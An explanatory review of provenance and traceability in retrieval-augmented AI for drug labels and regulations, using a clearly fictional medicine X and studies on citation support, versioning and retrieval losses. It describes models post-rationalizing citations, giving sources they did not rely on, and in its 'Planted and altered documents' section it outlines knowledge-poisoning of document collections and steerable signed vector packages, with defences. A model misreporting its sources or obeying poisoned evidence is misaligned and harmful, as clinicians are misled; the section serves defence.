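# Keeping sources traceable in retrieval-augmented AI for clinical and regulatory information

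## How a retrieval-augmented answer is made and what it means to trace it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. People use it to question bodies of text too large to read through, such as drug labels, clinical guidelines and regulatory guidance. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* because a model that keeps all its knowledge in its trained parameters is hard to update and cannot show where a statement came from. A separate store of documents, which engineers can replace and readers can open, was meant to help with both problems. More recently, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* describes being able to trace provenance as a critical advantage of RAG over a model working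 alone.

Provenance is the record of which document a piece of text came from, the document's version, the text's location in it, and anything done to the text since. Traceability is the ability of a reader or auditor to follow a claim back to the passage and document version it is based on. A system can store detailed provenance and still offer little traceability if it loses the record at some step between the source file and the displayed answer.

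### Why clinical and regulatory work is exposed

Small differences in wording, version or population can change the right answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016) required new labels for metformin, a diabetes medicine. The old labels strongly recommended against the drug for some patients with reduced kidney function. The new labels were to expand its use among such patients and change the measure of kidney function that prescribers use. A passage from an old label is genuine and official, but it now gives the wrong answer for some patients. Such changes are routine enough that the FDA keeps a database of them, which goes back to January 2016, according to its *Drug Safety-related Labeling Changes (SrLC) Database Overview*.

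The right source depends on the country as well as the date. In China the package insert is the legally binding reference for a medicine, so the tool described in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* uses only package inserts. *RIRAG* (2024), a study of question answering over regulatory documents, notes that these documents are updated often and also refer to one another, so a reader may need several of them to understand one rule.

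A named person is accountable for the result, as when a prescriber signs for a dose. Writing about toxicology and regulatory science in *Evidence-based AI*, Luechtefeld and Hartung (2026) hold that people must remain accountable however much of the work an AI system does. The accountable person needs to know whether a number came from the drug label or from the model.

### An invented example: medicine X

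Medicine X and the documents in this table are fictional. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) shows how well the kidneys filter blood, and a lower number means they filter it less well.

| Invented document | Status | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| Label of medicine X, version 4 (2026) | Current | Maximum 50 mg daily for an eGFR of 30 to 44 |
| Label of medicine X, version 3 (2023) | Superseded | No dose adjustment above an eGFR of 30 |
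| Guideline of a medical society | Professional advice, separate from the label | Consider a lower dose in frail patients |

A clinician asks for the maximum dose for a frail patient with an eGFR of 38. The system answers, "The maximum dose is 50 mg daily, and 25 mg is recommended in frail patients [label]".

That sentence contains two claims, a claim being the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. The 50 mg maximum is in version 4 of the label, but the 25 mg recommendation is in none of the three documents. The guideline asks prescribers to consider a lower dose and gives no figure. At some point the system changed "consider" to "recommended", added a figure (perhaps half of 50), and presented the result as label text. The advice might be sensible, but it is an inference, and nothing in the sentence lets the clinician see that. This is called interpretive opacity,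 which means that the reader cannot see where source text ends and the model's interpretation begins, or how one led to the other.

### From the document to the screen

*Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into an offline phase, which builds a searchable index, and an online phase, which runs whenever someone asks a question. *From reviews to real-time*, written for dentists, compares the offline work to building a library and making its index cards. The comparison suits provenance because tracing a source depends on what was recorded about it when the index was built.

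Source documents usually come with good identifying information. DailyMed, the US National Library of Medicine's website for drug labels, has a *RESTful API*, an interface for software, that provides each label's version number, version history, date of last update, status (active or archived) and a set ID that stays the same across versions. A developer who saves only the download, as "label.pdf", loses most of this information before any AI is involved. The loss matters more in a mixed collection. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a collection of 14 textbooks and 109 American and European guidelines and consensus documents, dated from 2012 to 2024. In such a collection, only the date and the issuing body distinguish current advice from outdated advice.

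Software then extracts the text and cuts it into passages, also called chunks, which the system will store, retrieve and give to the model. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. Cutting up a drug label can separate the advice from its date. As LIMSWiki's *Structured Product Labeling* explains, the US format introduced in 2006 puts the revision date in the opening Highlights section, so a passage from the detailed dosing section further down does not carry it. A passage can also lose its link to the document it came from. For the study *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Angiographic Prediction of Coronary Physiology*, researchers merged three cardiology guidelines, from 2021, 2023 and 2025, and a scientific statement into a single PDF, then cut the text into pieces of 500 characters, roughly 80 words. The file name therefore no longer shows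 which document a piece came from. A RAG system can avoid these losses by storing source details with each passage. *CDTD-Agent*, a diabetes-care system, keeps the source type, title, section and citation information with its passages.

An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and the index stores these vectors. A vector encodes what a passage is about but is not designed to record where it came from, so the title, version and date are kept only if someone stores them beside the passage as metadata.

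When a question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too, scores the passages against it (often by the dot product of the two vectors) and takes the highest-scoring few. Dosing sections of successive label versions tend to share most of their wording, so versions 3 and 4 of the label for medicine X could easily score about the same, and the superseded version could rank first. While producing the answer, the system has an exact record of which passages it found, in what order, and in which state of the index, but this record is lost once the answer appears unless the system logs it.

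Writing is the step at which the connection between source and sentence gets loose. In the original design the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over the retrieved passages $z$:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The system weights each passage by how well it matched the question, so even in principle the answer has no single source. Lewis and colleagues could at least inspect these weights. In one variant of their system, which can draw on a different passage for every token (a word or part of a word), they examined the weights as the model wrote the book title *The Sun Also Rises*. One passage had a high weight at the word "Sun", and after that the weights evened out. They concluded that the model could complete the title from its own parameters, so a single phrase can draw on both retrieved text and what the model learned in training.

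Sunil and colleagues describe a pipeline that joins the question and all the retrieved passages into one text, which the model then continues. This is simpler, but it yields no separate weight for each passage. If the model also writes the citations, the marker "[label]" is itself generated text, with no mechanical link to whatever produced the words before it. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026), a paper on tax compliance, attributes the weakness to engineers optimising standard pipelines for relevant and fluent answers, which may never show which source supports which claim.

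Then a professional reads the result, usually in a hurry. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, makes checking less likely. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest that when checking is laborious, readers may take the mere presence of citations as a sign that they can stop, though they have not measured this. They also point out that retrieved, inferred and generated statements look the same in a fluent paragraph.

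*Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* (Proestel, Jeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a real regulatory system that gives some idea of where errors arise. A team from FDA and IBM loaded 711 guidance documents into an IBM application and recorded the title, issue date, status, topic, product type and responsible office of each. Clinical experts then scored the answers of GPT-4 Turbo. That model dates from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the causes are more likely to still apply. Of the 15 answers that the experts found incorrect or irrelevant, 11 went wrong before the model began writing. The system retrieved the wrong document in four cases, retrieved the wrong section in four, and failed to extract text from the PDF in three. Only one answer was a hallucination, which the team defined as a clearly false statement without support in the text.

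### Five questions behind one citation

Peng and Feng separate three questions about a marker such as "[label]": whether the source exists, whether it supports this particular claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), a proposed specification for the record that an AI answer should carry, raises two more: whether the model relied on the source when it wrote the claim, and whether anyone can recover the evidence later. Ozturk and Aydiner both belong to the organisation that develops the system they describe, and their results are internal, but their distinctions can be judged without trusting the product. These distinctions are useful mainly because a system can pass on one and fail on the next.

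Whether a cited document exists is the easiest thing to check. Looking up a fabricated reference shows that there is no such document, and a RAG system can block most fabricated references by accepting only citations to documents it has retrieved. Misattribution is harder to detect. It means citing a real document for something it does not contain, or giving a real identifier that belongs to another document. The 25 mg claim is a misattribution, and a clinician who clicks on its citation finds a genuine label for the right medicine.

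Citation support is whether the cited passage contains what the claim asserts; many papers call it citation correctness. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed testing it by asking whether an ordinary listener would affirm the sentence "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the source passage and $s$ is the claim. The checker first adds any context from the conversation that the claim needs to be understood on its own. For medicine X, the resulting sentence is "According to version 4 of the label, the maximum dose for a patient with an eGFR of 38 is 50 mg daily." A listener would agree, since 38 lies between 30 and 44. "According to version 4 of the label, 25 mg daily is recommended for a frail patient with an eGFR of 38" fails the test. It would also fail with the guideline as the source, because the guideline contains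 neither the number nor the recommendation, so the claim itself has to be changed.

Reading the cited passage cannot show whether the model relied on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this reliance citation faithfulness. Their formal definition sets three conditions: the cited document is among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital can take "Berlin" from a retrieved document and cite it, or it can produce "Berlin" from memory and then find a document that agrees and cite that one. The two answers look identical to the reader. The second route is called post-rationalization, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, are among those who have since induced it experimentally. Models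 can also answer correctly when the documents don't contain the answer. On one standard set of questions, the original RAG system was right in 11.8% of such cases.

Even when a passage supports a claim, clinicians should care whether the model relied on it, because the source may change. Suppose the model learned the 50 mg maximum in training and cites version 4 only because it matches. When version 5 lowers the maximum to 40 mg, a model that relies on the passage will give the new maximum, but one that relies on its training may keep writing 50 mg. Testing for reliance therefore means changing the source and checking whether the answer changes too. Ozturk and Aydiner report a small trial of this kind in which all five answers followed the altered source, though they did not complete the planned protocol. A model can also rely on a source that does not support its claim. If it got 25 mg by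 halving the label's 50 mg, it used the label, but the label does not contain the claim.

A source is fit if it is current and right for this patient and this jurisdiction. Had the system retrieved version 3, it might have answered "No dose adjustment at an eGFR of 38 [label]". The document exists, the passage supports the claim, and the model may well have relied on it, but the patient could get too high a dose. The "according to" test is not designed to detect this, since Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures. Fitness also covers how much authority a statement carries. A label's maximum dose and a society's suggestion to consider a lower one are different kinds of instruction, and a prescriber may weigh them differently. Ozturk and Aydiner describe a related property, authority fidelity, which fails when a system presents unsupported content with unwarranted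 confidence, or presents its output as a decision when it should only support one.

Recoverability is whether someone can reconstruct the evidence behind an answer later, after the documents, index or model have changed. In Ozturk and Aydiner's example, a system cites exactly the right passage, but someone has since overwritten the document. They distinguish recoverability from evidence visibility, which means that a reviewer can inspect the evidence today, in the right place and the right version. So far, they have only proposed tests for recoverability. According to *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI*, an untraceable decision in a clinical trial may be discovered only at an audit or inspection, when it may no longer be possible to reconstruct it.

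Documentary anchoring, which visibly ties each claim to an exact place in an identified version of a document, would prevent this. Luechtefeld and Hartung ask for much the same in what they call a chain of custody, with every extracted fact linked to an exact span of source text and every inference labelled as an inference. The version is easy to get wrong. On DailyMed, a download link that contains only the set ID fetches the latest version of a label, and fetching an older one also requires the version number. If the log for medicine X records only "[label]", an auditor who follows that reference after version 5 appears will find a maximum of 40 mg and may well conclude that the system made up the 50 mg figure.

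## Preparing the documents so that each passage keeps its identity

A person reading a drug label can turn back to check which medicine, version or patient group a sentence refers to, but a language model has only the passages the system retrieved.

### What splitting removes

The table shows what can be lost when software splits the documents on medicine X into passages. Both the medicine and the extra label text are fictional.

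| Missing from the passage | What the model receives | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Maximum 50 mg daily" | The dose could belong to another medicine |
| Section path | "Patients tolerated doses up to 100 mg" | A trial result looks like dosing advice |
| Population | "Start with 10 mg" | An adult gets a dose meant for children |
| Table header | "30 to 44, 50 mg" | The range could be an age or a weight |
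| Footnote | "50 mg*" | A warning about another medicine disappears |
| Exception | "No dose adjustment for older patients" | The next sentence excluded those with poor kidney function |
| Version and date | "No dose adjustment above an eGFR of 30" | Superseded advice looks current |
| Legal status | "Consider a lower dose in frail patients" | A society's suggestion looks like a label requirement |
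| Jurisdiction | "Maximum 50 mg daily" | A clinician applies another country's limit |

Many of these losses occur because the software cuts text at a fixed length, regardless of where a rule begins or ends. Cutting at the document's own boundaries helps, but a complete unit can still depend on text outside it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (De Martim, 2026), a paper on legal retrieval, gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One sub-item only lists religious bodies, and the clauses above it state the rule that governments may not tax them. Someone who asks whether religious organisations pay tax could get the list alone, which is authentic constitutional text but doesn't answer the question.

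A system may store the whole hierarchy and still give the model only the sub-item. Similarity scores can't prevent this, because they measure how closely a passage matches the question, and the clause that governs a sub-item may not resemble the question at all. The system therefore needs a separate rule that attaches the governing text whenever it retrieves a dependent fragment.

A simpler fix is to add the title and headings to each passage before indexing it. This works when they contain the missing context, but it can miss a definition or an exception in another chapter. In their review of AI systems for company documents, *From Documents to Decisions*, Wang, Cheng and Chang (2026) list cross-page dependencies and intertwined exception clauses among the features that lead to wrong inferences even when a system uses retrieval.

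### Why similarity search cannot pick the valid version

Without dates, passages from versions 3 and 4 of the label for medicine X look equally valid. Similarity search doesn't show which is current, because it scores passages by their text. The text of version 3 didn't change when version 4 replaced it, so its vector and its score for any given question stayed the same.

De Martim makes the same point by asking whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added housing to Article 6 in 2000. But successive versions of Article 6 share most of their words, and a system that holds only today's text will find housing there and probably answer yes.

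The remedy is to filter before ranking. For a question about date $T$ in jurisdiction $j$, the system considers a passage $p$ only if

$$\text{from}(p) \le T < \text{to}(p) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{jurisdiction}(p) = j$$

where "from" and "to" mark the period in which the passage was valid, and "to" stays open for a current document. Only then does the system rank what is left by similarity. Version 3 never competes with version 4 for a question about today, and a pharmacist reviewing a prescription from 2024 gets version 3. If nothing passes the filter, the system should report that it holds no valid version. De Martim specifically rules out substituting the nearest one.

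This requires more than one date per document. De Martim borrows a distinction from database research between valid time, when a rule has effect, and transaction time, when the official system recorded it. A law may take effect months after publication, or apply to events that happened before publication. A hospital should also record when it loaded the document. Suppose version 4 took effect on 1 March 2026 and the hospital loaded it on 20 March. The system's answers were based on version 3 for nineteen days, and an investigator needs both dates to see why.

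If the index keeps old versions, a section that stayed the same through four of them appears as four identical passages. These can fill the top results and push out other useful passages. Storing the unchanged passage once, with a list of the versions that contain it, avoids this but requires software that compares versions section by section.

### The chain of acts behind a text

Even the correct text for a given date can mislead, because official acts can change a rule's effect without changing its words. De Martim's example is the presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution. Its wording dates from 1988, and someone who retrieves only that text will miss the later rulings on how it applies. In 1991 a ruling allowed prison sentences to begin after a second court had upheld the conviction. A 2009 ruling required a final judgment first, a 2016 ruling removed that requirement, and decisions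 in 2019 restored it.

De Martim therefore wants a legal system to be able to return the chain of acts behind every provision:

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{e_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{e_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{e_n} s_n$$

Here $s_0$ is the provision as first enacted, and each later event $e_i$, such as an amendment or a ruling, turns the state $s_{i-1}$ into $s_i$. Similarly, the text of a drug label can differ from the advice in effect. After the FDA announced its new advice on metformin in 2016, manufacturers still had to revise their labels. Until they did, a system holding only labels would have retrieved the old advice and correctly marked it as coming from the current label.

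PROV-O, a vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a standard way to record such chains. It describes entities, the activities that produced or changed them, and the agents responsible. Version 4 of the label would be an entity derived from version 3, the revision would be an activity, and the manufacturer would be an agent. But as de Martim points out, a system can store a full PROV-O record for every provision and still return only the current text. In an ordinary RAG pipeline, the model gets the text of the passages, and no step reads the provenance data unless a developer adds one.

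Adding only some of a passage's identifying information can also make errors harder to notice. If the version 3 passage has a section path but no date, it looks more trustworthy than a bare fragment but is just as outdated.

De Martim argues from legal theory and a review of existing methods, and reports no experiment comparing systems. The full design needs experts to model each body of law, and may also be more than a collection of drug labels requires. Manufacturers reissue a label as a whole document, while an amending law often contains only the new wording, so someone has to work out the combined text. The case for a full chain is therefore stronger for regulations than for labels.

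### Rules that differ between countries

*Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) tests how accurately models answer questions about the differences between Chinese and US rules on drugs and related products. Its 11,444 multiple-choice questions are based on 134 Chinese regulations and 195 documents from the US Code of Federal Regulations, all valid as of December 2025. Some of the differences are large. China requires independent buildings with dedicated equipment for making blood products, while the US rules emphasise a layout that prevents contamination.

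In July 2026, Fu and colleagues put the questions to four models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, without giving them any documents. Overall accuracy ranged from 83.21% to 86.43%. Every model scored between 4.42 and 8.98 percentage points lower on questions that compared the two countries than on questions about only one. Fu and colleagues did not count types of error, so the results don't show how often a model applied one country's rule to the other.

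The comparisons were hard for people too. Two experts who reviewed part of the collection agreed on whether a comparison was sound in only 72.5% of cases. One published sample item gives no fixed US timeline for reviewing a clinical trial application. Yet under section 312.40 of the US drug regulations, a trial may generally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency puts it on hold. The passage behind the item probably didn't contain this rule. Someone who sees only one passage can easily conclude that a country has no rule when the rule is in another section.

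The study supports checking comparisons carefully, but it didn't test any way of preventing the errors, including the version-controlled sources, automatic citation checks and mandatory expert review that Fu and colleagues suggest. A jurisdiction field lets a system exclude Chinese rules when answering a question about US law. A question comparing the two countries' laws needs both sets of rules, so each passage must also keep its jurisdiction field when the system passes it to the model.

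### Faults already in the sources

A system can correctly trace a claim to a published paper and still repeat that paper's mistakes, including references to studies that don't exist.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) report an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. For each of the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the main index of biomedical literature, their software compared the title in the reference with the title in that record. An AI model removed mismatches that were probably formatting slips, and the software then searched four databases for the remaining titles. The team counted a title found under another identifier as a reference error and a title found in none of the databases as a fabricated reference.

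A review of published biomedical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. In the first seven weeks of 2026, it was one in 277. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the rate was 57% higher in review articles, which a medical RAG system is likely to include because they summarise a field. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), a statement from the lead researcher's university, reports that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

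The true number could be higher or lower. When reviewers checked 500 of the software's decisions, its precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of its findings may be wrong. The team did not estimate how many fabrications it missed, and it left out the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. It also could not determine how many fabrications came from AI tools. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the research ethicist Mohammad Hosseini says inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

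A RAG system can retrieve a genuine document that contains a fabricated reference. If the model copies "as a 2024 trial showed" from a real review and cites the review, a rule that allows citations only to retrieved documents won't catch the fabricated reference.

A related problem arises when the system cites a review in place of the original study. Suppose a review of medicine X reports that a trial found fewer falls at lower doses. A reader who checks the review can confirm what the reviewers wrote but not what the trial found. Following the review's reference to the trial may not settle it. Earlier research found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP. The passage record should therefore mark each document as primary or secondary, and link a secondary claim to the original if the team has found and checked it.

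A source may be retracted after it is loaded, and nobody should then rely on it. In mid-2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for research did not answer all five correctly for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some research tools rely on databases that are not regularly synchronised with PubMed, though they could not establish the cause.

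These products have changed since, but two other findings support the same remedy. A news report quoted on the research blog beSpacific says that Consensus, one of the three research tools, cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without a warning. After the company added better retraction data, it cited five. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted articles, and they described between 82% and 88% of them as not retracted. By chance, a comparison set contained three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in the title. The models recognised the retraction in eight of nine cases when given the full text of these articles. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that models can use the retraction status when the text they are given includes it. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science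 Walking*, similarly argues that a system cannot give retracted evidence less weight if the status is missing from its context.

Documents that users upload bypass any check made when the collection was built. Tay identifies uploaded PDFs of retracted papers as a blind spot in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. A PDF saved before the retraction has no notice on it, so the system has to look up the paper's identifier to check whether it was retracted.

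### Planted and altered documents

Someone who can write to the collection, or to a source that feeds it, could also introduce errors deliberately. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models health questions together with helpful, harmful or deliberately misleading documents. The misleading documents made the answers agree substantially less with the medical evidence, but the answers could still agree with it when helpful documents were also present. The models received the documents directly, so the study doesn't measure how often a search would find a planted one. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers systems that retrieve medical images as well as text, reports that subtle misinformation can lower diagnostic accuracy without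 the model correcting it from its own knowledge.

A hash function turns a file into a short string that changes if anyone changes the file. *Absolute Governance* (2025), a paper on managing company contracts, describes the basic check of computing the hash when storing the data and again when retrieving it. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed since it was stored, but a document that was false when it arrived will still pass. The team should keep the hashes somewhere that a person editing the documents cannot access.

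Digital signatures add evidence of who issued a file. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes two checks for signed media files, and the same logic applies to documents. The hash in the signed record must match the content, and the signer's certificate must lead back to an authority the recipient trusts. But someone can strip the signed record from a file, so an admission rule should reject an unsigned file from any source that normally signs.

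A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the content is true. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) study document packages that include precomputed vectors. In their earlier work, a harmful package with a valid signature passed every check. They also point out that a signature does not prove that the vectors match the text, so a package can contain harmless passages and still distort the search. For a small collection, the simplest solution is to compute the vectors locally from approved text.

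Their packages also illustrate good admission rules. Each update lists what it adds, replaces or deletes. Several editors must sign any change to an existing passage, and a log helps prevent a return to an older state. In their tests, layered checks rejected all twelve attempts to abuse the update process. Filters that look for suspicious text can also help. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that systems with such filters performed close to the original systems, but they designed the filters against one known attack.

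If a bad document gets into the collection, its identifier and hash let the team find and withdraw every passage made from it. The team also needs logs to find the answers that used those passages.

### A procedure and a passage record

A team could prepare the label of medicine X as follows:

1. Download the label from the official source, keep the original file and compute its hash.
2. Record the identifier, version, dates, status and jurisdiction before extracting any text.
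3. Extract the text and compare it with the original, especially tables and footnotes. Save this text, because the character positions refer to it.
4. Split at section boundaries and attach headings, population, table headers, footnotes and exceptions. Store this added context separately from the exact wording, so that nobody later quotes it as label text.
5. Check for withdrawals and retractions, and have a second person approve the document.
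6. Test the index with a question about a past date, one about another country and one whose answer depends on an exception.
7. When version 5 takes effect, enter an end date for version 4 and keep the record.

The invented record below belongs to the passage "Maximum 50 mg daily for an eGFR of 30 to 44."

| Field | Value | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | medx-us-label | Confusion with another document | Matching identifiers across sources |
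| Version | 4 | An auditor opening version 5 by mistake | Storing every version |
| Validity dates | From 1 March 2026, no end date | Answers from superseded or future text | Finding the date of effect, which may differ from the publication date |
| Date loaded | 20 March 2026 | Confusion about what the system held on a given day | Almost nothing, since software can add it |
| Section path | Dosage > Reduced kidney function > Adults | Loss of topic and population | Reliable detection of headings |
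| Character range | 18,204 to 18,248 | Vague citations to a whole label | Saving the extracted text and the software version |
| File hash (SHA-256) | 9f2c41… | Unnoticed changes to the file | Little computing, but separate secure storage |
| Status | Current label, primary source, checked 1 December 2026 | Use of withdrawn text, or of advice as if it were a label | Repeated checks for as long as the passage is in use |
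| Jurisdiction | United States | Use of another country's rule | Expert judgement when a document covers several countries |

The character range counts from zero and excludes the end position, so it covers exactly the 44 characters of the passage. The saved copy matters because the same numbers will point to the wrong text if new extraction software adds a single space earlier in the label.

Status is the field most likely to become wrong, because it depends on events outside the document. The team should store it apart from the fixed fields, with the date of each check, and decide in advance what the system does when a check is overdue. If the passage gives a maximum dose, the cautious choice is to withhold it until someone confirms that the label is still current.

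## Retrieving enough evidence and recognizing when there is too little

A passage with a complete record is useful only if it reaches the model. The system ranks the passages, then fits the highest-ranked ones into a limited space, and it can lose the answer at either step.

### How passages reach the model

Many systems search twice. A keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, scores passages by the words they share with the question, so it is good at finding exact drug names. A vector search can also find a passage that expresses the same idea in other words. The two kinds of score are not comparable, so systems often merge the rankings instead, using reciprocal rank fusion:

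$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}(p)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{vector}}(p)}$$

Here $r$ is passage $p$'s position in each list. Suppose the dosing passage for medicine X is third in both lists, and a trial summary is first in the keyword list and tenth in the vector list. The dosing passage scores 2/63, or 0.0317. The trial summary scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, so the dosing passage ranks higher.

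Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) used this method in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* to search a German guideline on oral cancer, which they had split into passages of about 400 tokens. A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, then rescored the top 20 passages, and the system gave the best five to the language model.

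The retrieved passages have to share the model's input with the instructions and the question. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on a phone and has room for only 4,096 tokens. Fitting passages into the available space is called packing. If the passages are too long to fit, the software shortens or drops some of them, possibly without warning.

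Ozturk and Aydiner measured how much evidence software can lose when it packs retrieved text for the model. They took 250 questions that their collection could answer and checked whether the text containing the answer survived each step. The search selected that text for 221 questions, but the packing software cut it for 118 of them, so it reached the model for only 103. After they repaired the software and allowed 8,000 tokens, packing kept the text for all 221 questions.

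Ozturk and Aydiner's check was crude, because an answer of "6" counted as present if the text contained "16" or "600". A stricter rerun that matched whole words still found losses in 130 of 219 cases, and none after the repair. Both checks measured only whether the text was present. They did not test whether the repair improved the answers.

Packing losses can also make a retrieval log misleading. A log written before packing includes passages that packing later drops, so a rule that allows citations to any retrieved document would accept a citation to text the model never received. The system should save the model's final input and accept citations only to passages in it.

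### What experts found in a broad medical collection

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) followed the evidence through each step of a medical RAG system. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 annotations covering 200 questions. Half came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered every question with and without retrieval. When retrieval was used, the models received the 16 highest-ranked passages from a collection of PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks, medical education articles and clinical guidelines.

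Each question had a list of must-have statements, the facts that a correct answer needs. The experts counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements. Only 22% of the passages (about 3.5 of 16) were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Together, the 16 passages supported 33% of the must-have statements. The figure was 40% for patients' questions and 26% for exam-style questions, whose long case histories may steer the search away from the main problem.

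The models then did poorly at picking out the useful passages. Of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant (precision), and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available (recall). Llama's precision was 43% and its recall 28%.

Retrieval made the answers slightly worse on average. The share of answers free of factual errors fell by 6 percentage points from 68% for GPT-4o and by 1 point from 39.5% for Llama. The share of must-have statements that Llama's answers covered also fell by 5.4 points, while GPT-4o's coverage barely changed. Experts who rated the same statements agreed only moderately on which were factually correct, so the smallest differences may not mean much.

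Some errors seem to have come from genuine sources, so checking that the sources exist would not reveal them. GPT-4o correctly treated a level of 28 ng/mL for the hormone prolactin as normal without retrieval, but called it abnormal with retrieval, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the question. When a patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at once, it answered 400 mg, a dose that several retrieved studies had used for other purposes.

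A statement can also be correct when its citation is not useful. GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. The experts judged relevance only by the must-have statements, so some of the irrelevant passages may have supported a minor one. Even so, a team that measures only accuracy could easily overlook poor evidence.

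The models also cited sources that were not among the 16 passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. The team could not verify 13% of GPT-4o's outside references and 77% of Llama's, many of which had invented titles or authors.

### Filtering passages and rewriting questions

Kim and colleagues then tried two remedies on five sets of multiple-choice medical questions. One was to filter out irrelevant passages before the model answered. Models that had not been trained for this task filtered poorly, and GPT-4o kept only 32% of the relevant passages. After training on 3,200 passages the experts had labelled, Llama kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant.

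The other remedy was to rewrite the query. The model first reasons its way to a provisional answer, and the system searches with that reasoning instead of the original question. This can remove distracting details from a long case history or add medical terms to a short question. On one question set, rewriting the query raised the share of passages the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

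Neither remedy helped consistently on its own. Together, they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on one set and 8.2 on another, compared with using no retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets, but did not improve on the three where it already scored above 86%.

Both remedies carry risks. The trained filter still discarded about a third of the relevant passages, and one of those could contain the exception to a dosing rule. A rewritten query includes the model's first guess at the answer. If that guess is wrong, for example that medicine X needs no dose adjustment at an eGFR of 38, the search may favour passages that support it. The log should therefore include the original question, the rewritten query and the discarded passages.

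### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The closest studies from 2026 repeat only parts of the design. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, also from 2024, on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually improved scores by no more than one or two points. The clearest gains came when the system searched PubMed to answer questions based on PubMed articles, where Llama-3.1-70B's score for overlap with the reference answers rose from 21.9 to 29.0.

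Ren tested a newer small model, Gemma 4 E4B, with 87 guideline documents and similar reference works. Better search software raised the share of relevant passages from 27% to 40% on questions written by nurses in Kenya. The answers still contained only about 13% of the key facts, compared with 18% when the model had no passages. A new prompt improved the answers, but the model still did better without retrieval. On another set of health questions, retrieval lowered larger models' scores more than Gemma's. An automated judge scored all these answers.

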